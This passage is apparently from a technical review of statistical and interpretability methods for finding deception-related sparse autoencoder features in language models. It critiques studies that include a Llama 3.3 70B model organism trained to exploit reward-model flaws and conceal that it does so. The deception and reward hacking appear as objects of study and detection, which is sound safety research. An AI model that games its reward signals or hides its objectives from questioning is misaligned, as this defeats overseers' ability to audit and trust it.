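A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feature responds to lies and truths equally. A p-value below 0.001 is strong evidence about a single feature chosen in advance, but weak evidence about the best of 65,536 features, because about 66 would get a p-value that low even if none of them had anything to do with lying.

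That figure assumes that all the features are live, meaning that they activate on at least some of the text, but many may not. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, roughly 65 per cent of the features never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that is always zero cannot produce a false alarm, so only live features should be counted.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 65,536 features and an error rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. This keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5 per cent. In the example above, a t-test (the standard test for a difference between two averages) gives A a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, so A passes easily. C narrowly fails at 9 × 10⁻⁷, and B fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶. With ten times as many examples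 and the same averages and spreads, all three would pass. Significance therefore depends heavily on the size of the dataset, and a feature can pass while barely separating the groups.

Researchers who plan to examine the whole list may accept a few false discoveries in order to miss fewer real ones. They can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, they choose a rate `q`, sort the `m` p-values from smallest to largest, and find the largest rank `k` at which the p-value is no more than `k·q/m`. They then keep the first `k` features. With `q` at 0.1 and 65,536 features, the limit at rank 43 is 6.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 86 times the Bonferroni limit.

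The basic guarantee for this procedure covers independent tests and some kinds of dependence, and SAE features often depend on one another in complicated ways. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, deals with this by using knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. Its values are random, but it has the same pattern of correlations with the other features as the original, and it has no connection with the labels beyond what the original features already carry. Enkhbayar trains one classifier on the originals and the knockoffs together and computes, for each feature `j`,

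```
W_j = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|
```

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its copy, so `W_j` is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below −t therefore estimates how many of the features at or above t got there by luck. The procedure picks the smallest t for which

```
(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)  ≤  q
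```

and selects the features with `W` of at least t. Enkhbayar applied this to the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. With `q` at 0.1, the threshold came out at 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 of 512 features. By the formula, at most 11 features can have had a `W` of −0.158 or less.

Knockoffs are useful in a search for lying features mainly because they test whether a feature adds information about lying beyond what the other features provide. Suppose a candidate separates lies from truths only because the lies contain more denials, and another feature in the set responds to denials directly. The candidate would pass a t-test, but the knockoff procedure could reject it. The procedure can rule out such a confound only if other features in the set capture it.

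Enkhbayar draws stronger conclusions than the method allows. The paper treats the 383 features that were not selected as noise or spurious correlation, but the procedure only limits false discoveries among the selected features and gives no estimate of how many real ones it missed. The paper also describes features with strongly negative `W` as misleading, although useless features should produce negative values about half the time. The 10 per cent limit on false discoveries is an average over repeated use, so the proportion in this list of 129 could be higher. The limit also depends on knowing accurately how the feature values are distributed, but Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a bell curve, which poorly matches features that are usually zero and never negative.

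To estimate the correlations, Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768. This could easily exclude a feature like B, which is inactive on 95 per cent of the examples.

### Confirming the ranking on new examples

Choosing features by rank also overstates their effect sizes. If all 65,536 features were live but unrelated to lying, the best of them would still reach a Cohen's d of a little over 0.4 on 200 lies and 200 truths. B and C, at 0.47 and 0.50, hardly exceed this. On new examples, the d of a feature that ranked high by luck would fall to around zero, and even a real lying feature would usually score lower than it did in the ranking used to select it.

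The remedy is to split the examples before looking at any feature, rank the features on one part and report scores from the other. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used 7,063 prompts and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction to choose features for tasks such as naming a country's language, and kept 1,755 other prompts for their measurements. Splitting also makes the correction milder. If only 20 candidates are tested on the second part, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025 (0.05/20).

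The split has to keep related examples in the same part. If statements about the same city, or replies to the same prompt, end up in both parts, the second part is not really new data. Even a proper split tests only whether a difference is stable within one kind of data. Ma and colleagues ranked features on two datasets of written reasoning, one of mathematics problems and one of general questions. Across six combinations of model and layer, the two lists of 100 features shared only 11 to 32. If lying features behave similarly, ranking on lies about geography and on lies about hidden goals will give mostly different lists, and both could pass a held-out test on their own data.

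None of these steps deals with confounds. If every lie in a dataset follows the word "deceptive", a feature for that word will get an excellent score, remain significant after any statistical correction, and do just as well on held-out examples from the same dataset.

A high rank also does not mean the model relies on the feature. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, scores computed only from activations and outputs do not determine what changing a feature would do. In an example they chose to illustrate this, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

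### Concealment and confession in a Llama model

The independent researcher James Hoffend applied much of this procedure to a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that Anthropic and its collaborators released for practising audits. This model was trained to exploit flaws in reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it does so. The dataset has 3,573 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the model's objective and the other reveals it.

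Hoffend ran each reply through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50, and encoded the average with a public SAE of 65,536 features. Hoffend then used t-tests to compare each feature between concealing and confessing replies. Forty-three features passed the Bonferroni threshold, and 54 had a p-value below 0.001. The table gives six of the features Hoffend lists. The values of Cohen's d were calculated for this report from the p-values and the number of pairs, assuming independent t-tests.

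| Feature | Mean difference | p-value | Implied Cohen's d | Mean difference in the original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.15 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | 0.0171 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.0283 |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.13 | about 0 |
| 4028 | 0.0144 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 | not given |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 5.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.27 | 0.0015 |
| 15266 | 0.0056 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 | not given |

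The effects are very small. Of these six features, only 6725 reaches the conventional level for a small effect. With this many pairs, a d of about 0.12 is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. The differences are probably not due to chance, but none of these features could be used to reliably distinguish a concealing reply from a confessing one. The ranking also depends on which score is used, as in the invented example. Feature 53054 has by far the largest mean difference, but 6725 has the largest d.

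Hoffend read the texts that most strongly activate two of the features, 6725 and 53054. The texts for 6725 were stock self-descriptions such as "As an AI language model", and those for 53054 often opened by praising the question and then changed the subject. Hoffend calls these descriptions qualitative shorthand and makes no causal claim for them.

The first of three controls used a different dataset, which contrasts exploiting the flaws with not exploiting them. The features associated with concealment showed no difference there, which suggests that they don't simply respond to any preferred reply. The second control averaged over the whole conversation, and the effect disappeared. Hoffend infers that the pattern is local to the reply, but the prompt could also have diluted the effect, because it is identical in both members of a pair and including it in the average shrinks any difference.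 If the prompt is nine times as long as the reply, the difference shrinks to a tenth, and averaging before encoding could then remove it entirely. A better test would give the model the whole conversation but average over only the reply.

In the main analysis, the model processed each reply as a separate text, without the prompt with the question it was evading. The features could therefore respond to the wording of a concealing reply, but hardly to the fact that it withheld an answer to a particular question.

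The third control supports this reading. Hoffend ran the same replies through the original Llama, which had no hidden objective. Feature 53054 already showed half of its difference in that model. Feature 57634, which missed the Bonferroni threshold but recurred across runs, showed a larger difference in the original than in the trained model. These two features evidently respond at least partly to how the replies are written. Features 33404 and 6725 differed little or not at all in the original, so their differences depend on the training. But the dataset marks concealing replies as "chosen" and confessions as "rejected", the usual format for training a model on preferences. The trained model had probably seen these replies before, and the features may partly reflect that familiarity. Hoffend also points out that the SAE came from the original model, so it may describe the trained model's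 activations poorly.

The analysis has several technical weaknesses as well:

- **The type of test.** Hoffend's description mentions paired t-tests, but the published code runs independent ones. A paired test compares the two replies to each prompt directly, which removes variation between prompts. If the two replies tend to have similar values, the independent test is the more cautious of the two, so this mistake would more likely hide features than invent them.
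- **The direction of the difference.** The text says that all 43 features are more active during concealment. The code counts every feature with a small enough p-value, including any that are more active during confession.
- **A feature that misses the threshold.** Feature 4028 appears in the list of Bonferroni-significant features, but its p-value is about six times too large. It would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a rate of 10 per cent.
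- **Averaging before encoding.** This can erase any feature that activates on only a few tokens.

The averaging probably left most features at zero on every reply, so they were never really tested. If all 65,536 features had been active, about 66 should have had p-values below 0.001 by chance alone, but only 54 did, including the 43 with much smaller p-values. The study is better evidence that some differences exist than that these 43 features are the main ones.

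In the follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend acknowledges that paired tests would have been more appropriate and that averaging first may obscure sparse features. He also measures four features after each of three training stages. The model first learned about the flaws from documents, then learned to exploit them, and finally learned to resist questioning about them.

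| Mean difference after | Feature 53054 | Feature 6725 | Feature 33404 | Feature 57634 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | −0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0493 | −0.0173 |
| Learning to exploit | −0.0046 | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | −0.0369 |
| Learning to resist questioning | 0.0398 | 0.0122 | 0.0168 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the features for deflecting questions, 53054 and 6725, emerge only in the third stage. This fits 6725 well but 53054 less well, because 53054 already showed a difference of 0.0200 in the original Llama, which vanished in the first stage and returned in the third. Feature 33404 showed its largest difference after the first stage, before the model had learned to exploit the flaws or to hide that it was doing so. Hoffend suggests that this feature may be a crude "hide this" signal, but the same numbers would fit a feature that tracks the documents' subject matter.

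## Writing the label from the texts that activate a feature most

A ranking identifies features only by number, so researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Those passages show a small and unusual part of the feature's activity, and they usually come from text quite unlike the replies in the comparison. If a feature ranks near the top in a comparison of lies and truths, and its strongest passages all concern people deceiving one another, the label "deception" may still not describe what the feature responds to in those replies.

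### From passages to a label

An SAE has too many features for people to read, so language models write most labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline whose scoring methods several later studies reuse. For one feature, it works like this:

1. Run the language model and its SAE over about 10 million tokens of text, and record where the feature is active.
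2. Select 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active.
3. Mark the active tokens, list their values, and give the passages to a language model called the explainer, which writes a short description of what they share.
4. Give this label and a new batch of passages to a language model called the scorer, which predicts from the label alone which passages activate the feature.

By one estimate, writing the labels this way costs about $200 per million features. The choice of passages in step 2 matters most for what follows. Many pipelines take only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, while others also sample weaker ones.

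### What a feature page shows

Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for each feature of many SAEs. A typical page gives the feature's label, passages with the active tokens highlighted, and the output words that the feature makes more or less likely. GPT-4o mini labelled feature 14895 in one SAE for layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B "references to dishonesty and deception in various contexts". The feature's page is based on 24,576 extracts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens, and lists the feature as active on 0.051 per cent of tokens. If that rate comes from the same extracts, the feature was active on about 1,600 tokens, far more than people usually read before accepting a label.

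The favoured words are calculated without using any text. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the feature's direction by the same matrix shows which tokens' scores the feature would raise if no later layer changed its contribution. For feature 14895, the top token is "/false", at 0.19. The next tokens are fragments such as "inth", "akens" and "ushima", at 0.14 or 0.15. Only "/false" clearly fits the label, and its score is only slightly higher than the others.

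People can easily drop the label's first two words, "references to", and call the feature "the deception feature" in conversation. Those words matter because a sentence that refers to dishonesty, such as "The senator lied about the money", may itself be honest.

### Scoring the label

Paulo and colleagues score labels in several ways. In detection, the scorer predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, it predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In one of their experiments, labels had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 on both for a label chosen at random.

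An inaccurate label can get a high score because the inactive passages are usually chosen at random. For example, the label "deception" can score well for a feature that responds to any kind of secret, since random passages about gardening or football contain neither secrets nor deception. Harder tests use inactive passages that resemble the active ones. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three people a label and two similar texts, only one of which activated the feature. With Neuronpedia's default labels, the participants picked the right text for an average of 31 out of 50 features, compared with the 25 expected from guessing.

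A single label's score also depends heavily on which passages are randomly drawn to produce it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features at a time in two models while changing one part of the pipeline. When only the random draw of passages changed, stable differences between features accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7 per cent in the other. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features stayed fairly steady, so the scores are more useful for judging a labelling method than a single label.

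They found that detection was the most stable score and that fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the label. Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.59 for detection. Both results can be true because a score can agree with human ratings across many features and still vary a lot for any one of them.

### The top of the range and the rest of it

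Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages in a text collection, with a maximum value of 10. The numbers here are invented:

| Highest value in the passage | Passages | Betrayal | Keeping a secret | Bluffing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 54 | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| Below 4 | 800 | 80 | 320 | 200 | 200 |

An explainer that sees the top 20 passages will write something like "betrayal of trust". Suppose the scorer recognises betrayal perfectly and no inactive passage contains any. Using this label, the scorer is right on 39 of 40 passages when tested on the top 20 and 20 inactive ones. It is right on only 58 per cent when tested on all 1,000 active passages and 1,000 inactive ones, because only 153 of the active passages involve betrayal. A label such as "what someone shows differs from what they know or feel" would fit the whole range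 better and would also cover poker players, actors and people planning a surprise party.

Suppose this feature ranked highly because it averaged 3 on replies written under a deceptive instruction and 0 on honest ones. The passages that best explain the ranking would be those with values near 3, which a researcher who reads only the top 20 never sees. Among passages with values below 4, role-play is two and a half times as common as betrayal.

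Paulo and colleagues describe a real feature with the same problem. Using the passages that activated it most, the explainer labeled the feature as representing buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. This label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Using passages from the whole range of activation, the explainer wrote a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature evidently responds partly to spelling, which the top passages did not show.

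The passages that activate a feature most in a collection may activate it less than other texts could. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model trained to write texts that activate a given feature. For 31 per cent of 512 features, the best of eight such texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens.

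### What the text collection contains

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning that the texts that activate a neuron most can suggest different labels in different collections of text. For neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model, the researchers found the ten sentences in each collection that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

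The researchers also did this for random directions, which they had no reason to think meaningful. Both annotators found a pattern in 82 per cent of those sets of sentences, compared with 80 per cent for neurons and 14 per cent for sentences picked at random. The researchers attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together and to each collection covering only a narrow range of English, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble one another. A consistent theme in the top passages is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that theme.

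Labels work better for SAE features than this history might suggest. Paulo and colleagues also labelled the features of an SAE with random weights, and those labels scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the scores of randomly chosen labels. The choice of text collection still matters. In a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of features never activated on 10 million tokens of web text, compared with 1 per cent on a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

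The main problem with using this method for lying is that general text collections probably contain few cases of a language model lying to a user. They contain novels, court reports and articles about fraud. They also contain lies by human writers, such as false reviews, but nothing marks these as lies. If a feature tracked the writer's own dishonesty, its top passages might look like ordinary reviews and sales pitches, and an explainer would label it that way. A feature for stories about liars would be much easier to label "deception".

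### When the highlighted token is not the cause

Highlighting shows where a feature is active, but the cause may be elsewhere, because each layer brings in information from other positions. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) showed this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They studied CLIP, a model that processes an image as a grid of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor. Using attribution, which works backwards through the model to estimate how much each patch contributed to the feature's activation, they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature activated only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

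The method was tested by adding patches back to a blank image in order of importance. The patches that attribution ranked highest restored the feature's activation better than the patches where the feature had been most active. Manual inspection of the first 100 features in each layer showed that, for about 14 per cent of those in layer 22, the patches with the highest activation didn't match the patches that caused it. Such features were rare in early layers.

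Han and colleagues leave text to future work, but the same problem is likely to arise with lying. Suppose a character says "I was at home all evening", and a feature activates on the full stop. The cause could be the word "home", the form of an alibi, or a sentence two pages earlier that put the character at the docks. Only the earlier sentence makes the statement a lie, and a 32-token passage would not include it. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to capture such long-range features poorly. Researchers can test whether the feature depends on the earlier sentence by removing that sentence and measuring the feature's activation again.

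### How often labels fail

He and colleagues tested labels by having a language model write new sentences from them and counting how many pushed the feature above half of its highest recorded value. For 300 features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 21 per cent of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's default labels did so. When stronger models wrote the labels, the share rose to 39 per cent for GPT-5 and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

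Some texts written from a label did not activate the feature at all. One feature had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML buttons did not activate it. The label was too broad, because the feature responds to the programming language Dart. GPT-5 had described another feature as responding to verbs in the third person singular, generalising one word from the passages into a grammatical rule. A sentence about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report did not activate this feature, but a list of invented film titles containing "Hates" activated it at four times its recorded maximum.

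The 21 per cent figure makes labels look somewhat worse than they are, because a label that correctly describes a feature's moderate activations would fail this test. 63 per cent of the default labels passed an easier test, in which sentences written from the label only have to activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do. SAEExplainer itself is a model that He and colleagues trained to write labels, rewarding those whose sentences activate the feature strongly. 46 per cent of its labels passed the harder test and 77 per cent passed the easier one. But they note that labels written to maximise activation lose some of a feature's broader meaning. For the invented feature above, this reward would favour "betrayal" over the label that fits the whole range.

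*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a similar check with single words. One of five related features, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", hardly responded to any of the test words.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, sort the failures by their source. The examples in this table are invented to show what each would look like for a deception label:

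| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed syntax | The label leaves out a shared surface pattern | "Deception", for a feature active on words that start with "dis", such as "dishonest" and "disguise" |
| Missed context | The label leaves out a shared topic or tone | "Denials", for a feature active only on denials in court |
| Noisy activation | The passages share no pattern | "Deception", because three of twenty unrelated passages mention fraud |
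| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | "Lying", for a feature active on "lied" and "lying" but not on "lie", which has its own feature |

The last failure is a gap in what a feature responds to, which people miss when they check one feature at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, Kim and colleagues found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated another feature. Each feature seemed well explained until an expert compared their passages. A lying feature with such a gap would fail to activate on some lies for reasons unrelated to lying.

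Three experts used the DECODE software to sort all 16,384 features of one SAE. They judged 45 to 51 per cent to be well explained and 43 to 46 per cent to be noisy. These shares are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest, often wrongly. A more worrying result for automatic labelling comes from a smaller reference set of 233 features, on which Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with a rule based mainly on label scores. The rule accepted 58 per cent of the noisy features as well explained. An explainer will usually produce a label even for twenty unrelated passages, and the scores often fail to reveal the problem.

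### Naming a feature from the comparison alone

Long and colleagues named features directly from the contrast between their truthful and deceptive prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they picked out the features whose average values differed most between the two kinds of prompt. In Llama, one top-ranked feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful prompt, and one at layer 32 almost only under the deceptive prompt. They call such features "deception-associated" and suggest that features in the middle layers suppress a truth signal while later ones amplify the deceptive answer.

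This approach avoids most of the problems with top activations. It uses the model's own task instead of novels and news, and it measures the feature at the values it takes there. But the name can't be more specific than the contrast. The two prompts differ in three pairs of words: "honest" and "dishonest", "truthful" and "deceptive", "correctly" and "incorrectly". A feature that responds to any of these words would produce the same result, so the design supports only a label like "more active after the dishonest-assistant prompt". Testing the suggestion about silencing and amplifying would require experiments that change the features, which Long and colleagues did not run.

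Claims that the model answers correctly even when told to lie can help narrow the label. On a set of varied factual claims, Llama answered 77 per cent correctly under the truthful prompt and 30 per cent under the deceptive one. These add up to 107 per cent, so Llama must have answered at least 7 per cent of the claims correctly under both prompts, apparently not lying despite the instruction to do so. A feature that still activates in those cases is responding to the instruction, while one that stays off is a better candidate for the label "lying".

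Reading a feature's top passages can also correct a name that comes from a comparison. Hoffend's feature 6725 would be called "concealment" based on its ranking, but its top passages contain stock AI self-descriptions, which suggest a much more mundane label. Agreement between the two methods is more encouraging, though a shared confound can produce it. The invented betrayal feature would look like deception both in its top passages and in a comparison between honest and deceptive roles, even though it would be responding to role-play in the comparison.

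### Sampling the whole range and describing the output

The most direct remedy is to show passages from the whole activation range to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues tried this on more than 500 features, and it significantly improved both fuzzing and detection scores. Labels based only on the top passages led to fewer false matches on inactive passages but more missed matches on weakly active ones.

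Wider sampling sometimes makes a label worse. For one feature, the top passages led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. Passages from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The weaker activations apparently made the pattern harder for the explainer to find. It therefore makes sense to write one label from each sample and check where they differ. For a candidate lying feature, researchers can add a third sample of passages with activations close to those the feature reached on the lies.

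Meng and colleagues instead train a language model to write labels from a feature's direction, without showing it any passages. But their training examples are labels that other models wrote from top activations. They also grade the new labels by agreement with labels of that kind, so an error shared by both would go unnoticed.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes features by their effect on the model's output. One method gives the explainer the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, calculated in the same way as the word lists on Neuronpedia. The other fixes the feature at a high value, runs the model on 32 short random texts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

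In a test of these descriptions, the model wrote text with the feature fixed high, and again with each of two random features fixed high. A judge model then picked the set of texts that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with labels from top activations, 57 per cent with labels from favoured tokens and 55 per cent with labels from changed tokens. Labels from top activations were better than the other two for predicting which inputs activate a feature. Combining the methods gave the best results on both tests, 6 to 10 percentage points above the best single method.

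The two descriptions of a feature often differ in substance. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases, and in 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one. In another 23 they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13 they had no clear relation. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Its top passages alone would have suggested the label "competition".

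Output descriptions also helped activate features that had seemed dead because no text in the collection activated them. Prompts built from the descriptions or their tokens activated 62 per cent of these features in SAEs trained on the model's main activations, and 9 per cent in SAEs trained on the output of one component within each layer. Most of the prompts that worked contained just one ordinary token after the start-of-text marker.

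Output descriptions may miss features that make a model lie. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that their methods can only describe features that vocabulary tokens can express. A feature that makes the model lie about a chess move would promote the name of the wrong move, which changes with every position, so the tokens it promotes most might include no word about lying. If a feature does promote "liar" and "fraud", it probably helps the model write about dishonesty.

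## Checking whether the feature tracks wording or topic

A feature can rank highly and have a plausible label because it responds to a cue that accompanies lying in the dataset, such as hedging, flattery or a prompt that begins "Pretend you are".

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary dataset in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that activates on each of them could represent "doctor" or "male". To find out which, researchers need an example of a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not. To check a lying feature, they need truthful replies that contain the wording or topic it might be tracking, and lies that do not.

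### Inserting the cue and searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind, though they studied features for reasoning rather than lying. Written reasoning contains both steps of argument and habitual words such as "wait", "let's" and "therefore", and a feature could respond to either. They compared 1,000 passages of written reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text and took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d as candidates. They did this in 22 configurations that differed in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score.

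They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must stay inactive when non-reasoning text contains typical reasoning phrases. And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

To test for typical phrases, they found the tokens on which each candidate was most active in the reasoning passages. They then added a few of these tokens to web passages of 64 tokens, typically three of the top ten. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage or inserting short sequences. Each feature's class depends on the largest rise in activation that any method produced:

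| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Significance | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | | 26% |

The shares combine the counts from the 14 main configurations. Across these, inserted tokens activated 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates, counting even small effects. Including the other eight configurations widens the range to 43 to 96 per cent.

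Counting small effects makes the problem look more uniform across models than it is. In Gemma-3-4B at layer 22, the candidates had an average d of 0.89 between mathematical reasoning and web text. Inserting a few tokens produced an average of 1.41, enough to reproduce the whole difference. In Gemma-2-9B the figures were 0.71 and 0.29, so something other than these tokens probably accounts for much of the separation. The researchers compared the altered passages with unaltered ones. Adding three unrelated tokens to the comparison passages would have shown how much of the rise came from disrupting the text.

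Features in the context-dependent class went on to a harder test. Ma and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's favourite tokens and passages, and asked it to guess what the feature responds to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- **False positives** are passages without reasoning that fit the guess. They counted if they pushed the feature above half of its highest value on reasoning text.
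- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages. They counted if the feature stayed below a twentieth of that value.

The search stopped once it had three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature met the criteria. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met them, nor did any of the 126 tested in the others.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on first-person planning, such as "First, I should consider the importance of consistency." It was also strongly active on "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." But it was inactive on a paraphrase that works out how many stickers Jane has left, so it evidently responds to a style of narration.

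Other counterexamples are more debatable. One false positive is a plan for ironing a shirt part by part, which arguably involves some reasoning. One false negative reads like a list of uses for machine learning in healthcare, so the paraphrase may have removed the reasoning along with the style. Gemini could also make up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, and a search that long might find exceptions to almost any label. Running the same search on features with uncontroversial labels would show how much it matters when a label fails this test.

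### Why a sparsity penalty can favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why SAEs might pick up cues. They model an activation during reasoning as

```
h = a · v_1 + b · g
```

Here `v_1` is the direction of a cue that is always present, with strength `a`. The vector `g` stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, spread evenly over `k − 1` other directions, and has an average squared length of 1, so `b` sets its strength. The SAE's decoder has exactly these `k` directions, all at right angles, and the feature values `z` minimise the squared error plus `λ` times the sum of their sizes. The result is

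```
cue:        z_1 = max(a − λ/2, 0)
variation:  average of (z_2² + ... + z_k²)  ≤  b² · Ψ(u)

            Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u
            u    = λ · √(k − 1) / (2b)
```

The penalty lowers every value by λ/2 and sets to zero any value smaller than that. This keeps a cue concentrated in one direction but removes most of the variation spread over many directions, because that variation has only a small value in each. The number `u` is the cut-off λ/2 divided by the standard deviation of one of those small values.

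For example, let `a` and `b` both be 1, so that the cue and the variation are equally strong, and let λ be 0.2. The cue keeps a value of 0.9, or 81 per cent of its squared length. How much of the variation survives depends on the number of directions:

| Directions for the variation | u | Upper bound on the share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

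The exact shares come from a formula in the proof. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty. With 10 active features and 900 directions, such an SAE keeps at most 19 per cent of the variation.

The model is idealised, as its authors stress. A real SAE has to learn its directions, has far more of them than the activation has dimensions, and computes feature values with an encoder that may not find the best ones. The model also assumes that `g` averages to zero, so reasoning has no stable direction of its own. This may be wrong for lying. If a language model represented "what I am saying is false" along the same direction in every lie, that direction could take the place of `v_1`, and sparsity would help to preserve it. The theorem favours stable directions over spread-out ones, whether they represent wording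 or meaning.

The theorem also describes an idealised code. In real SAEs, the features together can keep much of the information about lying, as Moustafa and colleagues showed using classifiers, though perhaps no single feature does.

How an SAE is trained also affects how much its features depend on particular words. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another, after removing cues such as "wait". One of their passage-level SAEs detected 66 per cent of cases, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5 per cent. A passage-level SAE might also help detect a lie that runs through a whole reply, though it might help less with one that depends on a single word.

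### Applying the tests to lying

The procedure below is a proposal for SAE features. Ma and colleagues tested only reasoning, and the closest experiments on lying tested probes.

It is sensible to first check how well simple properties of the text separate the two groups. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) found SAE features that separated good from bad mathematical reasoning. But a classifier using only the length of the text, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether there was a boxed final answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. The features were largely detecting whether the solution was complete. If sentence length and a count of hedging words separate lies from truths this well, a high-ranking feature needs especially careful testing.

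Researchers can test whether a feature tracks wording by adding that wording to truthful replies. If a candidate feature seems to respond to praise for the question, as one of Hoffend's concealment features does, they could add "That's a great question" to truthful replies, and a neutral phrase of the same length to others for comparison. They need to check that the altered replies are still truthful, because adding "not" can make a true statement false, and adding "I'm not sure, but" to something the model knows makes the reply less honest.

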